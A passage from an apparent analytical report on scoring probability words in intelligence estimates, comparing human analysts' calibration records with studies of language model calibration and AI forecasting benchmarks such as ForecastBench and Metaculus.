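The split is exact for words because every use of a word gets the same number. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that when numerical forecasts are grouped into bins, the split is exact only for the rounded forecasts, whose score generally differs from that of the original forecasts.

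### Midpoint, band or distribution

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, suggests either using the midpoint for each term or asking analysts or their readers what number fits it best. The next table shows how this choice changes the score for the same 200 judgments. Its last row uses the average number that the British analysts in Ho and colleagues' study gave each term.

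| Source of the numbers | "Very likely" | "Unlikely" | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO midpoints | 95% | 25% | 0.033 | 0.218 |
| US midpoints | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| UK midpoints | 85% | 30% | 0.016 | 0.201 |
| British analysts' readings | 83% | 28% | 0.012 | 0.197 |

The model's judgments are the same in every row and resolution stays at 0.0625, so it seems to improve only because the scorer chose different numbers for the words.

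Researchers who score language models face the same choice. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the common solutions: assign each phrase a value that people have given it, fit values to a small set of examples, or have a second model infer a number from the context. If the scorer fits values to past outcomes, and 70% of the claims a model called "very likely" were true, then "very likely" is scored as 70%. The model looks calibrated, even though its readers still expect something close to 85%. Using values taken from people also involves some arbitrary decisions. For its lookup table, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* reduced one survey's range for "likely", 55–85%, to its midpoint of 70% and then averaged it with figures from other surveys.

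A scorer can avoid choosing a single number for a word by checking whether the observed frequency falls anywhere in the word's band. On the US scale, "very likely" means 80–95%, but the events the model called "very likely" happened 70% of the time, 10 points below the band. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, and the events the model called "unlikely" happened 20% of the time, so the word passes, though it would have failed if one fewer event had happened. The same 20% would fail on the British scale, where the band is about 25–35%, and pass comfortably on NATO's, where it is 10–40%.

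The band test is fair in that it doesn't hold a writer to more precision than the word claimed, but a model with a bad record can pass it by adding easy judgments. If the model added 50 sure things to its "very likely" list, its record would rise from 70 of 100 to 120 of 150, which is 80% and passes. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) proves that no single-number score is strictly proper for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability. This means that no such score can make the honest range the only best answer, as the Brier score does for exact probabilities.

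Wang and colleagues treat a word as a distribution, a curve that shows how much weight each probability gets. They drew the curves from a survey of 142 radiologists. For "possibly", 17.6% of the radiologists chose the range 10–25%, 16.9% chose 25–75%, and a few chose less than 5% or more than 75%. A single midpoint can't represent this spread. A distribution can also separate "maybe" from "exactly equal probability", which both center on 50% but differ in width.

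To score a record, Wang and colleagues cut the scale from 0 to 100% into small intervals and let each judgment count partly toward each one. The observed frequency in interval $I_m$ is

$$\hat{r}_m = \frac{\sum_n P(S \in I_m \mid x_n)\, y_n}{\sum_n P(S \in I_m \mid x_n)}$$

where $y_n$ is the outcome of case $x_n$ and $P(S \in I_m \mid x_n)$ is the weight that the word used for that case places on the interval. ECE is then the average gap between these frequencies and the probabilities in their intervals. A midpoint is the special case in which a word puts all its weight on one number, and an even spread across the band is another.

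Scoring a word as a distribution over probabilities penalizes vagueness. Suppose a writer's "unlikely" events happen exactly 32.5% of the time. The writer has no error under the midpoint method and passes the band test. But if the scorer spreads "unlikely" evenly over 20–45%, the average gap is 6.25 points, because most probabilities in that range differ from 32.5%. It is debatable whether the writer or the language is at fault. For the 200 judgments, the even spread gives the same ECE as the midpoints, 15 points, because neither observed frequency falls inside its word's band.

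The curves also have to come from either people or models. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-4o on science questions and got an ECE of 0.20 when the phrases and their curves came from a survey of people, but 0.11 when GPT-4o supplied both. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) had one model list the phrases and three smaller ones rate them, with some human ratings in the prompt as a guide. Using models is cheap, but they tend to assign higher probabilities to words like "likely" than people do. A model whose "likely" claims came true 80% of the time might therefore score as well calibrated on the models' curves, even though human readers expected 70%.

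Midpoints and the band test are probably enough for an office whose readers know the official scale, provided the office states which scale it used. Distributions make more sense for the general public, whose readings of a word vary.

### What rounding to seven words costs

Even a reader who knows the scale learns only which band a judgment is in. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy is lost this way in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave numerical probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band and calculated how much the Brier score got worse.

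They tried the seven bands of the US scale and seven bands of equal width. They also tried three bands, for readers who treat low, moderate and high confidence as probabilities, and two, for reports that use only "we assess" or "we judge". The project's superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Rounded to | All forecasters: mean loss | All forecasters: median loss | Superforecasters: mean loss | Superforecasters: median loss |
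|---|---|---|---|---|
| US scale (2015) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three bands | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two bands | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The percentages for superforecasters are huge partly because their original scores were so good. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 3%, the midpoint of the lowest US band, raises the penalty to 0.0009, which hardly matters. With only two bands, the forecast is rounded to 25% and the penalty rises to 0.0625, more than 150 times the original. The narrow bands at the ends of the US scale therefore help skilled forecasters, even though readers interpret them badly.

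Friedman and colleagues present their results as a case for using numbers instead of words. Their evidence against very coarse language is strong, but using the current US scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. The loss is probably larger in practice, because the calculation assumes that readers always recover the midpoint of a term's range. In one example they give, from before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favorable odds.

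After the researchers accounted for forecasters' overall accuracy, an hour of training in probability and working in a team predicted how much accuracy forecasters lost from rounding, but education and skill with numbers did not. People who think of themselves as poets, in Kent's sense, may therefore have more precision to offer than they suppose. The forecasters were volunteers, though, and made their predictions an average of only 76 days before the question closed.

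### The human record

Analysts in Alan Barnes's Canadian unit attached numbers out of ten to their words, so their forecasts can be scored without guessing what the words meant. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 of the unit's forecasts about the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. Barnes had a stake in the result, but two experts from outside the unit judged whether the forecast events had happened.

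The unit's Brier score splits into

$$0.074 = 0.016 - 0.182 + 0.240$$

The analysts' resolution was 76% of uncertainty, compared with 25% for the invented model and about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The area under the curve was 0.94. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and they seldom chose probabilities near the middle of the scale.

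Their calibration was also good, with a typical gap of 12.7 points (the square root of 0.016). Most of that gap was underconfidence, which Mandel and Barnes measured by giving each error a sign:

$$\sum_{p_k > 0.5} w_k(p_k - q_k) + \sum_{p_k < 0.5} w_k(q_k - p_k)$$

A positive result means overconfidence. The analysts' result was −0.076, so their probabilities were on average 7.6 points too close to 50%. The invented model's result is +0.025, which is close to zero only because its overconfident "very likely" and its underconfident "unlikely" nearly cancel.

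The Canadian analysts were most underconfident about hard questions and about those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect that this is because analysts have to defend every judgment to managers and skeptical officials. They consider underconfidence less harmful than overconfidence because it signals good judgment, but it might also weaken a warning that a minister needs to be clear.

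Underconfidence of this kind is easy to correct on paper. Mandel and Barnes pushed every forecast $f$ away from 50% with the formula

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

and found that $a = 2.2$ worked best, reducing the typical gap to 4.2 points. But they chose $a$ using the same forecasts on which they tested it, and they warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records. When they moved the results to the nearest point on the unit's own scale, 9 out of 10 became 10 out of 10. A correction that turns "almost certain" into certainty would be hard to defend after the first surprise.

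*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a follow-up by the same two researchers, found little sign that easy questions accounted for much of this success. Forecasts that analysts had singled out as key judgments were as accurate as the rest.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a larger and more recent study, found the opposite bias, overconfidence. It analyzes 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Participants estimated the chances that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. Some participants answered in words. The statements they rated "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they rated "remote" were true 12% of the time. Both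 figures are outside the current US bands.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed the benefit of that knowledge. Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274.

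These two results can be reconciled because the officials answered a survey from memory, while the Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions and consulted colleagues, and a manager reviewed their forecasts. The questions also differed in difficulty. It would be unfair to hold a model to the Canadian standard when it answers factual questions from memory, as the officials did, but a model that drafts a national estimate has to meet that higher standard.

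### Judgments that are hard to score

Many judgments never get a score. The outcome was ambiguous for about 20% of the Canadian forecasts that had numbers, and 16% of the unit's forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" and "might", which the analysts thought too imprecise to translate. When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous outcomes with partial credit, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090, and counting "could" and "might" as 50% raised it to 0.097, though both are still good scores. In the follow-up, however, 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts were too vague to code. Leaving such cases out favors writers who become vague when they are unsure. A model that wrote "may" for every hard question and "very likely" for every easy one would have an excellent record, because only its answers to the easy questions would be scored.

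Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, tried to score vague forecasts as written. They asked readers what probabilities were implied by the text of 14 published documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. Other people, who had not seen the forecasts, judged what had happened. Outcomes were difficult to judge for predictions such as Iran "backing down" over its nuclear program, and when two judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed only 79% of the time.

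The documents were well calibrated, with an average gap of 11 points, but their discrimination looked poor. Readers inferred an average probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that did not. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of what to publish. Authors write about hard questions and prefer to say what will probably happen, so most of their probabilities fall in a narrow range. A forecaster who judged 100 events and published only the ten rated near 75% would show almost no discrimination, however good the other 90 judgments were.

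Readers who infer probabilities may also mix in their own opinions. Mandel reanalyzed a study in which five analysts gave their own forecasts on a question, then read a US intelligence report and estimated what probability it implied. The two sets of numbers correlated at 0.52. The probabilities the analysts attributed to the reports scored worse (0.252) than their own forecasts (0.194), so the reports may have looked worse than they were. Using a language model as the reader would not remove this problem, since Belem and colleagues found that models' beliefs affect how they interpret someone else's "likely".

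Some warnings change the outcome. Suppose State B reads a warning that State A will likely move two brigades, and it reinforces the border. State A may then call off the move, and the scorer records a miss even though the warning was right and useful. The analyst could write "likely, unless State B reinforces", but that forecast can't be scored once State B has reinforced. Mandel and Barnes left conditional forecasts, 15% of the unit's judgments, out of their analysis.

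Small records are also misleading. If a writer's "very likely" events really happen 80% of the time, there is about a 1% chance that 70 or fewer out of 100 will happen, but about a one-in-three chance that 7 or fewer out of 10 will. Rare events need even more cases. If the events an office calls a "remote chance" really happen 10% of the time, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that none of 20 will happen, and the office might wrongly conclude that the rate is safely below 5%.

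These calculations assume that the judgments are independent, but in intelligence they often are not. A hundred forecasts about one war can all fail for the same reason. Friedman and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the forecasts for each question, which reduced their 888,328 forecasts to 380 cases.

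## How well calibrated language models are

A language model that drafts an estimate has to judge both existing facts, such as whether Kent's airfield was military, and future events, such as whether the Blanks would lengthen its runways. Researchers measure its confidence in existing facts with questions that have known answers, and its forecasts with events that happen after its training data ends. A model may do well on one task and badly on the other, because its confidence in a fact can sometimes reflect whether it learned that fact in training, but its training data doesn't contain the outcomes of future events.

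### Eighty models and a multiple-choice test

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three measures of confidence in 80 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law, without searching for information. One measure used token probabilities. If a response has $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, its confidence is

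$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

The root keeps long responses from getting very low confidence scores just because they are long. Sixteen tokens with a probability of 0.5 each get a confidence of 0.5 instead of their product, about 1 in 65,000. Another measure was the probability the model stated. For the last measure, a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, read each response and scored how uncertain its hedges sounded.

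On average, the hedges beat the next-best measure by roughly 10% on both calibration error and discrimination. But Maverick assigned the number to each hedge, and a human reader or an official scale might assign a different one. Belem and colleagues found that a model's own beliefs affect how it interprets someone else's "likely". Maverick did well when it took this test itself, so it may have scored some wrong answers as uncertain because they conflicted with its beliefs.

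Something similar happened with the smallest models. They often ignored the instructions, and Maverick tended to rate their muddled responses as highly uncertain. Many of those responses were wrong, so the small models appeared to express more uncertainty when they were wrong. Tao and colleagues checked Maverick's scoring only in a small experiment.

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to its calibration. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B, in its reasoning mode, got 67% of the questions right, about 15 percentage points less than GPT-4.1. It still had some of the best results on all three measures, while GPT-4.1 was poorly calibrated. Calibration and discrimination were also almost unrelated when measured from hedges.

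Reasoning step by step reduced the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. Discrimination was over 10% better in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Intelligence analysis has more in common with history than with mathematics, so an average over all subjects probably overstates how good a model's discrimination will be in that work.

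### Two models from 2026

Newer models can be much better calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions, again without search. Sonnet got 92% right and DeepSeek 91%. The researchers measured confidence by asking for a probability along with the answer, asking afterwards how likely the answer was to be true, and counting how many of three further answers agreed with the first.

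| Model | Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 4.8 points | 0.049 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Asked afterwards | 7.5 points | 0.061 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement of three more answers | 14.4 points | 0.148 | 0.790 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 2.9 points | 0.042 | 0.956 |
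| DeepSeek Flash | Asked afterwards | 13.3 points | 0.132 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement of three more answers | 6.4 points | 0.057 | 0.765 |

A low Brier score is easy to get when most answers are right. Giving every one of Sonnet's answers a 92% chance of being right would score 0.074, and giving every one of DeepSeek's a 91% chance would score 0.083. The probabilities the models stated reduced these scores by about a third for Sonnet and about half for DeepSeek, so they contained information about which answers were wrong.

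Agreement between repeated answers was less informative, because a model can repeat a mistake. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. An office that checks a draft by running it several times would miss such errors.

With so few errors, all these figures are rough. They also depend on the answer key. Automatic marking had counted several correct answers as wrong, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". When a correct answer given with high confidence is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident, so some of the overconfidence in other studies may come from bad keys. Rewording the question about confidence moved the probabilities by 4 to 8 points on average, although the answers stayed fixed.

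Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and attach a probability to each claim. The probabilities averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, but 83% is high for false statements and counts as "very likely" on the US scale.

### Threat reports on hacking groups

Intelligence reports are usually longer and less clear than trivia questions. The closest test to intelligence work is in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 cyber threat intelligence reports. These reports describe who carried out a hacking campaign and how, and they averaged about 3,000 words. The models had to pick out the hacking group, the start date of its campaign, the software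 flaws it used and its method of attack.

Earlier studies reported better results using single sentences or paragraphs. Full reports are harder because they mention other groups and older attacks. One report on the group APT37 described emails with malicious links, but a passage could be read to mean that the method of attack was unknown.

The researchers measured accuracy for all three models but calibration only for GPT-4o, because the other two did not provide token probabilities. They calculated GPT-4o's confidence in each answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The next table shows GPT-4o's results with instructions but no worked examples. The last column gives the score GPT-4o would have had if its confidence in every answer of a given type had equaled the share of those answers that were right.

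| Item to find | Share of answers right | Calibration error | Brier score | Score with one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 87% | 16 points | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72% | 25 points | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Software flaws | 67% | 28 points | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Method of attack | 53% | 13 points | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The fixed confidence would have scored better in every row, although it was chosen with hindsight. An office that used GPT-4o's token probabilities to decide which answers to trust would have been badly misled about campaigns and software flaws. The figures for methods of attack look odd, since the Brier score should be below about 0.43 when the average gap is 13 points. The two scores in that row were probably computed differently.

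Training GPT-4o further on similar reports made most of its results worse. Its accuracy on campaigns fell from 72% to 58%, and its calibration error rose from 25 to 48 points. When the models had to give a group's type and methods from its name and a short description instead of a report, GPT-4o's calibration error was 45 points for type and 47 for methods.

Mezzi and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready for this work. That was fair for the three models they tested, but all three are now old. The researchers also did not ask GPT-4o to state a probability, which might have been better calibrated than its token probabilities. In other respects the test was easier than intelligence work. The reports were public and covered campaigns from 2008 to 2020, so the models may have seen them in training. The models also only had to find what a report said, not judge whether it was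 true.

### Forecasts from memory

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. The table shows results for the roughly half of the questions that were settled on or after June 30, 2025. A forecaster who answered each of these questions with the same probability, equal to the share that ended in "yes", would score 0.216, or 0.217 on the smaller set that Sonnet 4.6 answered.

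| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The Claude models' error was 11% to 15% lower than that of a forecaster who knows only how often the answer is "yes". This improvement equals resolution minus calibration error, so it doesn't show how well calibrated a model was.

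Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. Opus 4.1, whose training data ends in March 2025, had the best score, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse. This is surprising because the training data runs to August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so it could have included some of the "future" events.

Geopolitics, the category closest to intelligence work, had only 34 questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on them and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. About four wrong answers given with complete certainty would produce a gap that large, so it is a poor basis for choosing a model for an intelligence agency.

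Analysts read about a question before they forecast, so these scores reflect what the models learned in training more than how they would perform at work. Li and colleagues expect internet access to improve the scores.

### Forecasts with a search engine

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compares four AI agents' forecasts for the men's soccer tournament with probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds. All four agents could search the web, and each gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. The researchers collected the forecasts about 24 hours before each of the 104 matches, so no result could have been in the training data.

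The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so it is not comparable with the scores for yes-or-no questions. A forecast that gives each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667.

| Forecaster | Top pick correct | Brier score | Calibration error of the top pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 68.3% | 0.469 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 11.6 points |
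| Grok, Expert Mode | 68.3% | 0.471 | 9.7 points |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.473 | 11.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 6.8 points |

The agents were almost equally accurate, and all favored the same outcome in 92% of matches. They differed more in calibration. Gemini's probabilities for its top picks were the best calibrated, but it had the worst Brier score, which also depends on how it divided the remaining probability between the other two outcomes.

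All four agents were underconfident about their favorites, but this was partly luck. Favorites also did better than the bookmakers' odds implied, and over 104 matches chance alone can easily move a success rate by 5 points. These results therefore don't show that the models are underconfident in general.

The agents' probabilities closely followed the betting odds, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast, but it bet against the market's favorite in 58% of its play-money bets and lost 18% of what it staked. Gemini mentioned the market in only 12% of its forecasts, yet its probabilities were still close to the market's. It may have reached them from news about the teams, or it may have read the odds without saying so. The difference matters for questions with no betting market, where Gemini would have no odds to read.

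### Models against the best human forecasters

Bookmakers' odds set a high standard, but intelligence agencies are more likely to compare a model with skilled people. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports an earlier round in which superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

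By July 2026 several systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's performed best, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. These systems may use search and other tools. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, retrieves recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

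ForecastBench has dataset questions and market questions. Dataset questions are about published series such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, which suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

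Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them statistically. The superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier research found that they do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

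Market questions raise another problem because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) found that, up to August 11, 442 of 527 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price. None reliably beat it, though a Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. Equal scores on these questions may therefore show only that both forecasters stayed close to the price.

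Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a comparison that avoids some of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots in the same season. The bots can search the news but cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts into a team forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

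| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer difference is tiny and could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.935). Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led every Metaculus competition "by a large margin", but this was no longer true in spring 2026.

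Individual professionals still have a slight lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so an agency that averaged every available model would probably do worse than one using a few good ones.

Like the ForecastBench rankings, these scores measure overall accuracy rather than calibration alone. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This could happen if the professionals were usually slightly closer to the truth but sometimes confidently wrong.

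Informed opinion has changed along with the scores. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August 2026, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a 2025 judgment that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but AI agents then held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, an open contest.

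### What AI was expected to do for strategic warning

When bots were still losing badly, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examined whether AI could warn governments of wars and coups. The report, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, drew on published work and interviews with officials, academics and companies. It found no AI system that could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints or their consequences.

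The report gives two main reasons. The first is that wars and coups are rare, and governments have not collected data about them systematically. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but a coup is not just a larger version of ordinary politics. The second is that crises often depend on individuals, who may act on impulse or hide their intentions. The Arab Spring, for example, began after a fruit seller in Tunisia set himself on fire, and no agency would have been tracking him.

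The interviewees saw more promise in monitoring the conditions that make conflict likely and working out what could happen after a shock. The report compares this to tracking dry wood and predicting a forest fire's path without knowing when someone will strike the match. Some interviewees doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a war would begin.

The report's general picture of AI forecasting is out of date. It came out in April 2025, in the quarter when Metaculus's bots trailed the professionals by 20 points, and that gap has almost disappeared. The report itself expected rapid change. It also advised analysts to treat AI output as a data point instead of finished intelligence, but a year later the CIA disclosed that it had produced an intelligence report without human authors.

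The finding about flashpoints still stands because none of the later tests measured it. A model can have a good average score on many questions and still miss every war. Suppose that 2% of the border crises an agency watches lead to an invasion. A model that always answered 2% would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of about 0.02, better than the Canadian analysts' 0.074, but its forecasts would give no warning of an invasion. A test of strategic warning has to check whether the model's probability rises before an invasion and stays low otherwise.

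### From public questions to secret files

Forecasting for an intelligence agency takes many of the same skills as forecasting in a tournament. Metaculus prompts its bots to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about. An analyst could approach the brigade question in the same way. The spring tournament also covered geopolitics, elections and nuclear risks. The Canadian unit's record shows that people can forecast many of the events that governments ask about. An agency's model would have secret reports as well as the news, and the extra evidence should help a forecaster that can judge how reliable it is.

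The best reason for doubt is that models may owe part of their success to other people's forecasts, which aren't published for most of the questions in a classified file. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the markets did. By its own account, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. In September 2025 superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The cut came, but this is weaker evidence of the superforecasters' advantage than Good Judgment suggests. A forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.006 worse, and a single event can't show that 100% was justified.

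The models in the Polymarket test seemed to have little forecasting skill without market prices, but they also had no news, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the missing prices. A proper test would give a current model the news with all odds and published forecasts removed.

Deception is a separate problem, and it can ruin calibration even if a model reasons well. Suppose State A moves its brigades in 20% of crises like the present one. Before a real move, a human source reports it in advance 80% of the time, and when no move is coming, a false report appears 10% of the time. The chance of a move after such a report is

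$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 67\%$$

which is "likely" on the US scale. Now suppose State A wants to frighten its neighbor and plants false reports, so that one appears in half of the crises in which no move is coming. The same calculation gives 29%, or "unlikely". The report reads the same in both cases. A model that had learned from ordinary news how often such reports are true would say 67%, and would be wrong by almost 40 points.

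None of these tests deliberately fed a model false evidence and then measured its calibration. Models trained on the news have probably seen plenty of propaganda and bluffing, and human analysts also fall for planted reports, but GPT-4o had trouble with threat reports that were merely cluttered. A second model may not catch the first model's error either. On the Polymarket questions settled after June 2025, different models' errors had an average correlation of 0.62, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions.

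The evidence is also limited because tournaments use questions with precise answers. Polymarket, for example, needs them because it has to pay out money. But nearly half the Canadian forecasts in Mandel and Barnes's follow-up study were too vague to code. A model could be well calibrated on whether two brigades will cross a certain line by a certain date but poorly calibrated on whether State A is "preparing for war", and tournaments would measure only the first.

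Policymakers also want to know what would happen if they acted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions and asks how far this extends to other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as whether State A would call off a planned move if State B reinforced its border. Experts there told Alexander that models had improved but were probably still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which is impossible with a real crisis.

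Forecasters may also fail when the world changes faster than its history suggests. Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. One 5% event proves little, but he says such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Metaculus's bots are prompted to give extra weight to the status quo, which is good advice for most questions but fails in the cases strategic warning is meant to address.

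Language models probably keep some of their ability to weigh evidence and past frequencies when they work with secret material, but a calibration figure does not carry over, because it depends on the questions and on how reliable the evidence is. An agency could measure a model's calibration on its own material by having the model record a probability for every question its analysts are working on, using the same files, before anyone knows the outcome. The agency would need to assess separately the cases in which someone was trying to deceive it, and it may not identify those cases for years.

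## Likelihood and confidence in the evidence as separate judgments

Intelligence agencies rate the likelihood of a judgment separately from their confidence in it, because calibration does not show how well the evidence supports an estimate. Likelihood is how probable the judgment is, and analytic confidence is how well evidence and reasoning support it. Analysts usually rate confidence as low, moderate or high. In Directive 203, ODNI bases this rating on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic.

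### Two coins and two sources

Suppose a laboratory has tossed a coin a million times and half the tosses came up heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. Now suppose a stranger has a second coin that may be bent, but doesn't say which way. The chance of heads is again 50%, because nothing favors either side, but almost no evidence supports this estimate.

The difference shows when new evidence arrives. If each coin now comes up heads eight times in ten, the estimate for the tested coin stays at 50%. For the other coin, if every possible bias seemed equally plausible at first, the chance of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is

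$$\frac{h+1}{n+2} = \frac{9}{12} = 75\%$$

The brigade estimate can also have weak or strong support. With the earlier figures for an honest human source, one report of a coming move made the move 67% likely. Suppose a second source, on State A's general staff, confirms that the order exists and adds that State A carried out four of its last six such orders. The estimate is still 67% and the word still "likely", but an analyst could now reasonably raise the confidence from low to moderate.

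A second source usually changes the probability too. If a second informant were independent of the first and equally reliable, a matching report would raise the estimate to 94%, and silence would lower it to 31%.

### One sentence for each rating

ODNI bars analysts from combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence. An analyst may write, "State A will likely move two brigades to its border with State B within 30 days. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source." If the analyst instead wrote "We have low confidence that State A will likely move two brigades", a hurried reader could think the move is unlikely.

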